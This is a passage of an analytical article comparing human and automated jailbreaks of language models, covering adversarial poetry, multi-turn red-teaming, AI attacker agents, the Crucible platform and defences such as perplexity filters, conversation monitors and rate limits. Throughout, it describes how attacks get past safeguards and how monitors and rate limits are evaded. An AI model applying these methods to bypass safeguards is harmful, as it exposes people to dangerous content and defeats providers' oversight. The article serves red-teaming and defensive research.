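The hand-written poems did much better only on cyberattacks and loss of control, where the categories being compared match poorly. For example, the categories matched to cyberattacks include violent crime and intellectual property, and few of those requests have much to do with hacking. On weapons and manipulation, the ten hand-written poems averaged 50%, compared with about 44% for converted requests in the same proportions. Ten poems are too few to show that a difference of this size is real.

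*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, also suggests that the requests differed in difficulty. It tested Qwen3-14B, which was not among the original 25 models. Converting the AILuminate requests to verse raised their success rate from 10.4% to 46.9%, close to the earlier result. The study also tested 20 poems on the same four subjects as the hand-written set, each paired with a prose version. The model gave unsafe replies to seven of the poems and six of the prose versions.

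The study does not specify whether these were the original 20 poems. If they were, the poems worked about as often on this model as their prose versions, which worked about three times as often as the AILuminate requests. This comparison is approximate because people labelled the replies to the 20 pairs, while judge models labelled the others and people checked them.

The researchers may also have selected the hand-written poems for their success. One table lists them as the "Top 20" manually curated prompts, which could mean that there were others. But Pierucci told DW that the team wrote the first 20 prompts as poems, which suggests that they did not select them. Selection could account for most of the 19-point gap. If success rates varied between poems with a standard deviation of 20 points, writing 40 poems and keeping the best half would raise the average by about 16 points.

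DeepSeek-R1 wrote one version of each converted poem without receiving any replies from the target models, so it had no comparable chance to improve them. A fair comparison would give people and a model the same requests, number of drafts and feedback.

### What another poem costs

None of these studies recorded how long the poems took to write. If a person needed half an hour per poem and earned $20 an hour, writing 1,200 poems by hand would take 600 hours and cost $12,000. Converting 1,200 requests at one cent each would cost $12. The five example poems would add $50, regardless of the number of conversions.

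Hand-written poems would have to succeed far more often to make up for this difference in cost. On Claude Opus 4.1, where they had one of their largest relative advantages, each success would cost about $29 with hand-written poems and 18 cents with converted ones. However, hand-written poems would need about three queries per success, compared with about 18 for converted ones, which matters if the provider limits attempts.

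An attacker could also convert the same request several times. If each conversion had an independent 5.45% chance of success on Claude Opus 4.1, at least one of eight would succeed 36% of the time, about as often as one hand-written poem. In practice, the attacker would probably need more than eight, because some requests are harder than others and conversions of the same request resemble one another.

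Hand-written poems are also harder to reuse than the template behind PRS, because each poem is written for a single request. The same poem can still work on many models, as the Icaro Lab poems did without any tailoring.

### What makes verse effective

Sorokoletova and colleagues tested which features of verse make the attack work by adding or removing one feature at a time in 30 pairs of poems and prose requests. Removing rhyme made five of the 30 successful poems fail, and adding it made seven of the 30 refused prose requests succeed. In those seven cases, the rhyme scheme had forced the researchers to replace alarming words with milder synonyms. They concluded that the milder words had caused the success, rather than the rhyme itself.

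No single poetic device was necessary or sufficient. The researchers attribute the effect to an accumulation of unusual features and the loss of words that models have learned to refuse. A language model can easily make both kinds of change, which may be why a single automatic conversion worked so well.

Sorokoletova and colleagues also instructed DeepSeek-R1 to disguise the request and try to obtain a harmful answer, so the conversion changed more than the style. The rise in success therefore reflects the combined effect of verse and deliberate concealment, although the 2025 study presented its poems as a test of style alone.

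### Would a perplexity filter stop a poem?

None of the Icaro Lab studies reports the perplexity of its poems, so the effect of a perplexity filter can only be inferred from the definition of perplexity. Poets often avoid the most probable word, which should make verse less predictable than prose on the same subject. In a WIRED article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the researchers describe poetry as "unpredictable, low-probability sequences".

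*Understanding Literary Texts by LLMs* (2024) found notably high perplexity in classical-style Chinese poems labelled as good, but very low perplexity in famous ones, probably because they were in the model's training data. A newly written attack would not have low perplexity for that reason. Formal rules can also make verse more predictable, and *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) notes that the strict rules of Tang poetry limit the choice of words.

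Even a difficult poem would probably pass a lenient filter, such as one that uses Alon and Kamfonas's perplexity limit of 1,000. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used GPT-2 to score personal narratives written by people and found an average perplexity of 22.8. A poem's tokens would have to be 44 times less probable on average than those of the narratives to reach the limit, which is unlikely for readable verse.

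A strict windowed filter might stop more poems, partly because they are long. The converted poems in Sorokoletova and colleagues' test were 3.3 times as long as the prose requests. If each window had an independent 0.5% chance of exceeding the limit, the filter would block 5% of texts with ten windows and 15% of texts with 33. Less predictable wording would raise both figures. However, the filter would also block harmless poems for the same reasons.

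Machine-written poems may pass a perplexity filter slightly more easily than hand-written ones. In *Voice Under Revision*, three AI models rewrote the narratives, and average perplexity fell to between 17.7 and 21.8. If the same happens with verse, the filter would favour the automated attack, whereas it works against GCG. However, the study covered only prose, and the differences are tiny compared with a limit of 1,000.

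Recognising verse is much easier than recognising a harmful request in it. Sorokoletova and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Qwen3-14B's attention patterns, which show how strongly the model draws on each part of the prompt. The classifier distinguished poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but similar classifiers were only about 66% accurate at predicting whether the reply would be unsafe. A provider could therefore send poems to a slower check of their meaning, but would gain little from blocking all verse.

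### Other styles and newer models

In December 2025, Queiroz called for independent replication. The follow-up studies described here all come from Icaro Lab, so they extend the result but do not independently confirm it.

*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) offers another rough comparison of human and machine writing. The researchers wrote 40 science-fiction stories by hand, each with a harmful procedure hidden in the plot, and asked models to analyse them as folktales. The stories succeeded 71.3% of the time across 26 models, including the 25 from the poetry study.

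Three months later, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write attacks in this style and four others, including theological debate and bureaucratic language. Theological debate had the highest success rate of the five, 64.7%, so the rate for the machine-written tales was no higher than that. Hand-written tales again had the higher success rate, but the requests again differed, as did most of the target models.

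Galisai and colleagues tested 31 models, including several released in 2026. The original AILuminate requests succeeded 3.8% of the time and the rewritten ones 55%. The rewritten requests succeeded 9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 16% against Claude Opus 4.6, 30% against GPT-5.4, 73% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. The judge models had instructions to mark doubtful replies as unsafe, which probably raised all these figures somewhat.

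The benchmark did not include verse, so it can't show whether newer models resist poems better than 2025 models did. GPT-5.4's 30% is far above GPT-5's 6% on converted poems, but the newer attacks also gave the model an analytical task designed to draw out the hidden procedure. The results show that a model can still turn plain requests into effective attacks in bulk, without a person rewriting each one.

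## Paid red-teamers in long conversations

A suffix or a poem has to work in a single message. In a conversation, an attacker can open with an innocent question, read the reply and approach the forbidden request over several messages. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, August 2024) reported that experienced red-teamers working for the data company Scale AI got past new defences this way on more than 70% of requests. Reported success rates for automated single-message attacks on the same kinds of defences were below 10%. The models tested are now old, and automated attackers can also hold conversations, so the size of the gap is only of historical interest.

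### How the red-teamers worked

Nearly all the red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before release. They were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees, and a few had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. At least six people attacked each defence. They typed into a chat window and saw only the model's replies, but could choose among three randomness settings.

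The test used 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The procedure for each request was:

1. One red-teamer had up to 30 minutes and rated the result as failed, partly successful or fully successful.
2. If the result was partly successful, a second red-teamer started from scratch, without seeing the first attempt.
3. A reviewer checked full successes. If the reviewer rejected one, a third red-teamer started again and a second reviewer checked the result.
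4. GPT-4o checked every jailbreak that a reviewer had approved, and a jailbreak counted only if GPT-4o agreed.

GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the approved jailbreaks, depending on the defence. Li and colleagues therefore consider their human success rates conservative.

All four defences were modified versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. RR and CYGNET disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content, and RR then usually writes gibberish. LAT trains the model to refuse even when something disturbs its internal activations. DERTA trains it to stop partway through a harmful answer. The models were tested without a perplexity filter or any other screening program.

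### What people and programs achieved

Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks, including GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, at their default settings. The table shows the share of the 240 requests on which each attacker succeeded and the average length of a successful human attack.

| Defence | People | Best automated attack | At least one of six automated attacks | Minutes per successful human attack |
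|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 13.9 |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 17.3 |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% | 12.6 |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% | 16.5 |

CYGNET's developers ran the automated attacks on it themselves, possibly with different system instructions, so those results are not strictly comparable with the human result. The contrast between human success rates over 70% and automated rates in single digits is clearest for LAT and CYGNET. People succeeded on only about half the requests to RR, and the automated attacks combined did fairly well against DERTA.

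The researchers published 537 successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts (about five each), as a data set called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). Judging by the success rates, the red-teamers had about 685 successes on HarmBench alone. The public set is smaller because the researchers removed sensitive material, including many requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

### Minutes of human work per success

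The times in the table leave out failed attempts. If one person spent the full 30 minutes on each request that nobody broke, the working time per success would rise to about 17 minutes for DERTA, 27 for LAT, 29 for CYGNET and 42 for RR. At $20 an hour, each success would cost between $6 and $14. Second attempts and reviewers' time would add to this, and experts probably earn more than $20 an hour.

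A second experiment shows how much time failed attempts can add. The researchers used unlearning to remove hazardous biological knowledge from Llama 3 8B, and the red-teamers tried to recover it by asking 43 questions. A successful attempt took 20.5 minutes on average, but the team spent 240 hours in total. The red-teamers succeeded on a smaller share of questions than they had against any of the four defences, so on at most 22 of the 43. The team therefore spent an average of at least about 11 hours of paid work per success. The red-teamers had no technical training in the subject, which probably made the task harder.

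A successful attack by a person does not necessarily cost orders of magnitude more than a successful automated one. Li and colleagues write that human red-teaming does cost that much more, which may be true per attempt. GCG, an automated attack, succeeded on 2.9% of requests to LAT. Alon and Kamfonas needed about 45 minutes of processor time per request to run GCG on a model of similar size, which costs $1.50 at $2 an hour. At that price, each success against LAT would cost about $52. Each success by a person would cost $9 at $20 an hour and $45 at $100 an hour. This is only a rough comparison, because GCG's settings differed between the two studies.

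Better defences and better tools both change how long a person needs to find a successful attack. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements of both effects at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A classifier screened sentences that a language model proposed for a story and rejected those in which a character got hurt. Contractors tried to write an injury that the classifier would rate as safe, which is a different task from jailbreaking a model.

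Some contractors had software that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score. Clicking a word brought up plausible replacements, ordered by how much they would lower the score. The attack was thus a hybrid in which the software suggested changes and a person decided which ones kept the injury in the story. The researchers then trained the classifier on attacks that had already worked and timed the contractors again.

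| Classifier | Minutes per attack, without software | Minutes per attack, with software |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on attacks | 20 (16 to 24) | 13 (12 to 14) |
| After training on attacks | 44 (31 to 67) | 26 (24 to 29) |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.)

The software cut the time needed for an attack by 35% to 40%, while the classifier's training roughly doubled it. Contractors using the software against the trained classifier therefore needed longer than those without the software had needed before the training. At $20 an hour, an attack cost about $4 to $15.

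These times are for a classifier with a lenient threshold. Contractors could submit text describing an injury once the classifier scored it below 0.05, but the researchers recommended rejecting anything above about 0.002. Attacks would presumably have taken longer at the stricter threshold, where the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless story excerpts.

Ziegler and colleagues also used GPT-3 to paraphrase the hand-written attacks. Human labellers found injuries in about 690 of the contractors' 1,492 training examples and in about 2,600 of the 12,514 GPT-3 paraphrases that the classifier accepted. The paraphrases increased the number of working attacks almost fivefold, but people had to read nearly five paraphrases to find each new one.

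### Human authorship or several turns?

Li and colleagues compared people who could send many messages with programs that could send only one. Their result could mean that people write better attacks, that attacks work better over several messages, or both. The test included neither people limited to one message nor programs able to converse, so it could not separate the two explanations. The Crescendo attack already automated conversations at the time, but its code was not yet public.

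On HarmBench, 91.6% of the successful attacks used more than one message. The other 8.4% used a single message and succeeded on about 6% of all requests, pooled over the four defences. The red-teamers weren't asked to succeed in one message, so this is a lower bound on how often they could. The longer attacks may not have needed all their messages.

A third difference was that the red-teamers adapted to each defence, while the automated attacks ran at default settings. RR reacted to particular words, so the red-teamers gave the model new words for the same things. Asking for the opposite of what they wanted worked well on DERTA and CYGNET but rarely on LAT, where one red-teamer switched to requesting a particular tone of voice. Boreiko and colleagues' results with PRS show how much using default settings can matter.

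Li and colleagues suggested condensing the conversations into single messages. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *One-Shot is Enough*, using simple rules to turn the user's side of each MHJ conversation into a bulleted list, a numbered list or Python code, with an instruction to answer every item in order. On GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, the condensed attacks succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time. Their success rates were up to 17.5 percentage points higher than those of the original conversations, and they used less than half as many tokens.

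The comparison favours the condensed versions, because their combined score took the best of three formats while each original conversation was tried only once. Still, the attacks kept most of their effectiveness when sent in a single message. A conversation may therefore help mainly while a person is composing the attack, by showing which wording the model accepts. A program can then send the finished wording to any number of models.

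Automated attackers also do better with more turns. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that the same attacker model succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. The extra attempts alone could explain this improvement, because five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would produce at least one success 88% of the time. But real attempts are rarely independent, and some of the gain probably comes from building on earlier replies.

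*MultiBreak* (2026) removed the advantage of extra attempts by giving single-turn and multi-turn attacks one try each at the same harmful goals. The multi-turn attacks still succeeded more often, and longer conversations did better than shorter ones. However, a different method generated the single-turn prompts, so the quality of the writing may also have differed.

Given these results, the use of several turns explains much of the 2024 gap, and little evidence remains that a human author is necessary.

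### Models that hold the conversation

*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Scale AI tested language models as a replacement for its own red-teamers. An experienced red-teamer persuaded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that helping to test other models would benefit safety. Placing a record of that conversation before the instructions also got other companies' models to cooperate, so the human work was needed only once.

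The attacker model then works in cycles. It plans an approach, talks with the target for a few turns, and receives a judge's verdict before planning the next attempt. It has access to all its earlier failures with that approach, and after a set number of cycles it starts again with a different one. A separate judge confirms the successes, because attackers might learn to pass the first judge without getting any real help from the target.

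With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the attacker, this method succeeded on 97.5% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o, about the same rate as expert human red-teamers. OpenAI's o3 was the best attacker against the more resistant Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeding on 60.5% of requests. Strategies written by human experts improved the results, especially against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) used a simpler arrangement in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*. They gave the same instructions to four reasoning models, which write out a plan before each reply, and let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models. The attackers had 70 harmful goals, and a conversation counted as a success only if a reply received the highest possible harm score.

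The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 goals succeeded in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. If every pairing had an independent 10% chance of success, 98% of goals would succeed at least once. The rates for individual models are more informative, though also pooled. As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of goals, compared with 12.9% for Qwen3 235B, which often revealed its plan to the target or began arguing for safety. At least one attacker succeeded against DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of goals and against Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.9%. When the researchers sent the requests directly, no target reached the highest score on more than 4.3% of them.

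The instructions listed tactics such as flattery and pretending to have an educational purpose, and the attackers mostly kept to the list. People had also spent time testing and improving the instructions. As with PRS's template, people did their work up front, and later attacks could reuse it. *SEMA* goes further and trains a multi-turn attacker by reinforcement learning without existing strategies or outside data, whereas OpenAI's GPT-Red had only limited training in conversations.

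Few of these studies report costs. *X-Teaming* (2025), which uses several cooperating models, reports turns and attack plans. A success against GPT-4o took an average of 4.3 turns and 1.6 plans, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet required 11 plans. Token use ranged from 1,647 to 5,330, depending on the target. If tokens cost $10 per million, each plan uses 5,330, and planning, judging and rereading the conversation multiply the total by ten, a success would cost about $0.90 against GPT-4o and $5.90 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a resistant target, the program would cost about as much as 17 minutes of a person's time at $20 an hour. Its main advantage there is that an attacker can run hundreds of copies at once.

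Success rates for automated conversations also depend heavily on how success is judged and how many exchanges and restarts the attack is allowed. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. One of them, Foot-in-the-Door, succeeded on 93% of requests to Llama 3 8B according to its own judge, but on 25% when three judges had to agree. X-Teaming's success on GPT-5 fell from 57% to 32% when the researchers allowed only ten exchanges with the target and no restarts.

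With equal budgets and all three judges, Crescendo came first on three of four targets, although it was the oldest and one of the simplest methods. The researchers then built CrescendoX, which writes prompts as Crescendo does, but revises them and decides when to retry as X-Teaming does. The table compares CrescendoX with the two original methods, using a limited budget and a single judge.

| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | CrescendoX |
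|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57.9% | 47.8% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 32.7% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% | 62.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% | 24.5% |

CrescendoX did best on 19 of the 21 models tested, all except Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The test predates the leading models of late 2026.

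The advantage people had over automated attacks in 2024 did not last against ordinary chat models such as GPT-4o. It is less clear whether it lasted against hardened models. CrescendoX's 71% success rate on the plain Llama 3 8B is about what Li and colleagues' red-teamers achieved on hardened versions of the same model. People may therefore still have been ahead on difficult targets, but they also had more time and could send more messages. None of these newer studies compared people with automated conversational attackers on those four defences under the same limits on time and messages.

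### Filtering one message or the whole conversation

Suppose a burglar asks a chatbot how a common patio lock works, then how long alarm companies take to respond, and finally how to tell when a family is on holiday. A locksmith, a homeowner or a neighbour might ask any one of these questions. A filter that reads each message separately can block the burglar only by also blocking many harmless users, because the evidence of intent is in the combination of questions.

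Li and colleagues' red-teamers often used this tactic, sending messages that seemed harmless separately but added up to a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues note that early screening models such as Llama Guard classify each message and reply independently. Keeping a running total of the scores, as Pratap and colleagues did, doesn't help much if every score is close to zero, so the filter has to judge the messages together.

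Reading the whole conversation would not help a perplexity filter much, because earlier messages usually make later ones on the same subject easier to predict. A gradual conversation would therefore look even more ordinary than its messages do separately. Some human attacks would still stand out. Li and colleagues give an example that replaces normal letters with similar-looking Unicode characters, which would probably raise its perplexity. They did not run a perplexity filter, so the share of MHJ that would pass one is unknown.

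A filter that judges meaning can benefit from the extra context, but it has more to read. If it rereads everything at each turn, a conversation of T equally long turns requires it to process

1 + 2 + … + T = T(T+1)/2

turns of text instead of T. For ten turns, that is 55 instead of 10. Storing earlier calculations can reduce the cost. Checking only at the end would be cheaper, but the user would already have the answer.

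The evidence for whole-conversation defences is mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested CrescendoX against NBF, a guardrail that tracks how a dialogue develops and is designed to keep it from becoming unsafe. The guardrail reduced the attack's success rate only from 88.7% to 84.1% on Llama 3 70B and from 84.3% to 81.1% on GPT-4o.

In another test, safety training on whole conversations protected a model better than training on single messages. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) scored the harmlessness of replies from OLMoE, a small open model, under attack by X-Teaming. The original model scored 0, and a version trained on single messages scored 0.20. Training on the whole dialogue up to the final harmful request raised the score to between 0.45 and 0.55. The model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose only from 0.17 to 0.19.

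A filter can miss an attack even when it processes all the text at once. Ha and colleagues condensed each attack conversation into one message containing every request, and these messages got past Llama Guard more often than the original conversations did. The researchers think the list or code format made the filter attend less to the meaning of the requests.

A provider can also screen the replies, since a successful attack has to produce harmful information in at least one of them. CYGNET's public chat page ends a conversation when the model's internal detector finds harmful content. The red-teamers used a programming interface that let them continue after an alarm. They succeeded 169 times without an alarm and 17 more times by continuing after one, so ending the conversation would have prevented only about 9% of the successes. An attacker can also start again in a new conversation or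 spread the questions over several, so a filter would have to connect conversations from the same user.

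## Hand-typed and scripted attempts on the Crucible platform

Users of Crucible, a free red-teaming platform from the security company Dreadnode, choose whether to type their attacks or send them with a program, whereas in the experiments described so far, researchers decided who or what would attack each model. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days ending in March 2025. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used any automation, and 47.6% of those on which they typed everything. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but much of it may come from which users chose to automate.

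Each challenge has a secret string, called a flag, which the user gets by making a language model break its instructions. Some challenges put the flag in the model's hidden instructions, while others let the model query a database or run commands on a computer. The platform checks the flag directly, so success does not depend on a judge model. Most challenges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral 8x7B, both long out of date, so the success rates are of historical interest only. Dreadnode also develops software for automated red-teaming, which gives it an interest in the result.

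### How the researchers identified automation

Crucible offers a chat page for typing and a programming interface for scripts, with example Python code. The researchers had to infer from the logs which sessions were automated. They defined a session as a series of attempts by one user on one challenge with no gap longer than five minutes, and sorted the sessions in three stages:

1. Simple rules labelled 7,603 clear cases. A session with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within any 60 seconds, counted as automated. One with ten requests or fewer counted as manual. The researchers also reviewed 159 sessions by hand.
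2. A classifier trained on these labels estimated how likely the remaining sessions were to be automated. It used the number of requests, the regularity of their timing, the variety of network addresses and the share of repeated requests.
3. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o examined the sessions that the classifier found suspicious, including the text of the messages.

This process labelled 868 of 19,823 sessions as automated. Mulla and colleagues think it probably mislabelled some regular typists as scripts. The opposite mistake is also likely, since a script that found the flag within ten requests would count as a person. The paper gives no rate for either mistake. It says a session counted as automated if either model flagged it, but GPT-4o alone flagged 881, more than the final total, so the actual rule must have been different.

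### Success per attempt and per challenge

Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. The two rates differ because users made repeated attempts and because a few very hard challenges accounted for many of the failures. One of these challenges, which required tricking an AI agent into running system commands, received 55,201 attempts, over a quarter of the total, and only 0.03% of them worked.

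Each pair in the table is one user and one challenge. The last column is the average number of attempts divided by the success rate, a measure of effort that *TRACE* (2026) also uses.

| Method | Pairs | Solved | Average attempts | Attempts per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing only | about 6,280 | 47.6% | 8.0 | 17 |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% | 472.5 | 680 |
| – automation only | 160 | 76.9% | not reported | not reported |
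| – automation and typing | 187 | 63.1% | not reported | not reported |

(The paper gives 472.5 and 8.0 as attempts per session. But 868 automated sessions of that length would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole data set. The averages do add up to the right total if they are per pair. Similarly, the paper's statement that 5.2% of users automated is correct for pairs.)

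Automated attacks had a higher success rate per challenge, but hand-typed attacks needed a fortieth as many attempts per solve. Part of the difference in attempts comes from the labelling rules, which treated very long sessions as automated and very short ones as manual. A few heavy users also raise the average, including one who made 37,698 attempts.

The median solve took 11.6 minutes with automation and 1.5 minutes without. The paper reports that typing by hand was 5.2 times as fast, although these medians give a ratio of 7.7. Both medians exclude failures. Timing began at the user's first attempt, so they also exclude any time spent writing a script beforehand. The times include breaks, and some users came back to a challenge days or weeks later, so the averages are far longer than the medians.

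### Who chose to automate

Mulla and colleagues point out that a user who can solve a challenge in five minutes has little reason to write a script, so automation should be more common on hard challenges. That would make automation look worse than it is. In fact, the challenge with the most automating users was an easy one, the first in this table:

| Task | Users who automated (approximate) | Solved, any automation | Solved, typing only |
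|---|---|---|---|
| Extract protected information (bear4) | 40 | 95% | 84% |
| Make the model write a set phrase (puppeteer3) | 35 | 72% | 52% |
| The same, harder (puppeteer4) | 26 | 77% | 60% |
| Extract a secret from the instructions (whatistheflag) | 20 | 100% | 71% |
| Make an agent run system commands (brig1) | 16 | 6% | 4% |
| Extract embedded knowledge (extractor) | 15 | 27% | 33% |
| Run unauthorised shell commands (turtle) | 4 | 75% | 8% |

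Automated attacks had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. The mix of challenges doesn't explain the overall gap. If the users who typed had tried the challenges in the same proportions as those who automated, they would have solved about 48%, almost the same as their actual rate. But the figures for single challenges are often unreliable because so few users automated. Fewer than ten did so on 17 of the 30, and the 75% in the last row comes from four users, three of whom succeeded.

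Differences between the users are harder to rule out. Someone who can write a script to attack a model probably knows more about programming and security than the average visitor, and might have done better by hand too. In *Don't Listen To Me*, people who rated their own knowledge higher tended to succeed more often. The average Crucible user tried about four challenges, so the researchers could have compared the same person's results with and without a script, but the Crucible paper does not report such a comparison.

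Users who automated were probably also more determined, since they had already decided to make the effort of writing a script. Anyone who typed two messages and left counts as a failure at typing. Typing failed in about 3,290 pairs. If half of these were people who gave up almost at once, excluding them would raise the success rate for typing to about 64%, not far below the 69.5% for automation. Some users came through organised events, including one in Singapore, and may have had little time.

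The lower success rate of mixed approaches has a similar explanation. To count as mixed, a user needed at least two sessions on the same challenge, and most people stop once they have the flag, so the mixed group is largely people whose first method failed. The paper recommends combining human ideas with automated testing. This may be good advice, but comparing 63.1% with 76.9% can't show whether it is.

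### Who wrote the wording

Mulla and colleagues give an example of a successful session with each method. In the scripted session, a script sent a chatbot 614 variations on a query to get it to reveal a forbidden database table. The last variation worked, though the model also refused the request in the reply that contained the data. In the hand-typed session, a person extracted a secret in 12 messages by presenting the request as a harmless game.

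The researchers argue that a person would have given up long before the 614th attempt. This is plausible, since users who typed their attempts made only eight on average. But the two sessions were on different challenges, so they don't show that typing would have failed on the first challenge or that a script would have been slow on the second.

The script's author may have written a template and a list of words to insert, or may have had a language model write the variations, and the study does not distinguish these cases. "Automated" on Crucible describes how the attempts reached the model, so a script that pastes in a person's sentences counts just as much as a search algorithm. The paper reports that automation helped by 37.1 percentage points with techniques usually associated with human creativity, which suggests that many of the scripts used ideas, and perhaps sentences, that came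 from people. The 69.5% is therefore evidence about the value of persistence and programming, but only weak evidence about whether machines write better attacks.

### Volume, timing and network addresses

Scripts and human typists behaved differently enough in the logs to be told apart. In the researchers' plots, scripted requests arrived at steady intervals, while typed ones came irregularly, with pauses in which the user read the reply and thought. A perplexity filter could not have distinguished the two if both sent ordinary English.

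The classifier relied most on the number of requests, then on the variety of network addresses, then on the regularity of timing. The top ranking for number of requests is partly circular, because the classifier was trained on labels based on request volume. The ranking for addresses is more informative because none of the labelling rules used them. A person typing by hand usually connects from one address, whereas a script may run on several rented machines or through a service that changes its address.

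Timing is also easy to misread. In tests for *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), AI agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type, but a script can wait longer before replying. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that the timing of web agents' requests depends more on the software around the model than on the model, and warns that the timing may change with the task or website. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) predicted that agents could be detected by their pauses to think followed by bursts of action. Its detector caught just as many agents without the four features meant to measure this pattern, because other browser behaviour was enough to identify them.

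Everyone on Crucible is attacking a model, but on most commercial services automation is not suspicious in itself, because businesses routinely send ordinary requests by script. Even a perfect detector of automation would mostly flag innocent users, as would a perfect detector of AI-written text. A provider therefore has to consider both users' behaviour and the content of their requests.

Anthropic did this with a different kind of abuse, in which competitors collected Claude's answers to train their own models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of only about 670 per account. Individual prompts could look harmless, but Anthropic identified the campaigns by repetitive prompts on a narrow range of subjects, coordinated timing, shared payment methods and related network addresses.

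Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for such connections as requests arrive. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. Once there is enough evidence against a group, a language model reads the suspicious requests together. The researchers tested the monitor on cyberattacks split into harmless-looking tasks across many accounts. With 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation, it caught 65.8% of the attacks and refused something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false positive rate.

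Six red-teamers then attacked the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers who changed accounts kept reusing versions of the same attack. People who retry a prompt can therefore produce a series of similar prompts, as a program does, though a shorter one.

Attackers can adapt to this defence too. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found that judging similar queries as a group cut the success rates of two automated attacks from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but modified attacks got through again. They also found that grouping raised the share of harmless traffic blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%.

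### What a limit on attempts costs each attacker

Mulla and colleagues recommend limiting the rate of requests to hinder automated attacks, but how much this helps depends on the kind of limit. Under Crucible's rules, more than 40 requests a minute counted as a sign of automation. A script held to that rate would need only 17 minutes to make the 680 attempts that an average solve takes. Such a limit would barely delay the script, and few people would notice it.

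A daily limit would have a much larger effect. At 50 attempts a day, an average typed solve, which takes 17 attempts, would finish on the first day, while an average scripted solve would take two weeks. Some typed attacks would also reach the limit, but nearly all of the delay would be to scripted attacks.

An attacker could get around the daily limit with 14 accounts. Per-account limits therefore work only if accounts are hard to obtain or the provider can tell that one attacker controls them. Anthropic found a single proxy network managing more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) counts the attacker's ability to evade such controls as part of the query budget, along with money, quotas and rate limits.

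Some automated attacks need so many queries that even a loose rate limit slows them considerably. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) describes one that cost only $330 but took 660,000 queries, which would take more than 11 days at 40 a minute. It also triggered so many safety flags that a provider would probably have banned an ordinary account.

Limiting the number of attempts protects a model only if attacks usually need more attempts than the limit allows. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that a limit considerably reduced the success of an automated attack on stronger models but made little difference on weaker ones, which the attack often broke within the first ten attempts.

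### How set-up time has fallen

For a single Crucible challenge, writing the script could cost more than running it. Suppose a person earns $20 an hour and needs a minute per attempt, while a scripted attempt costs a twentieth of a cent. Each solve would cost about $5.70 by typing and $0.34 by script, excluding the time spent writing the script. Scripting would be cheaper overall only if that writing took less than about 16 minutes per solve. The cost per solve falls if one script works on many targets, or if somebody else writes it.

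Language models can now write and run their own attacks on Crucible. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models the instructions and starter code that human users receive for 70 Crucible challenges, some of which do not involve attacking a language model. Each model usually had ten runs per challenge, with up to 100 steps per run. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 challenges at least once and succeeded in 46.9% of its runs. Including failed runs, it used about 113,000 tokens per success, or $1.13 at $10 per million tokens. Rereading the conversation at each step could multiply that cost several times.

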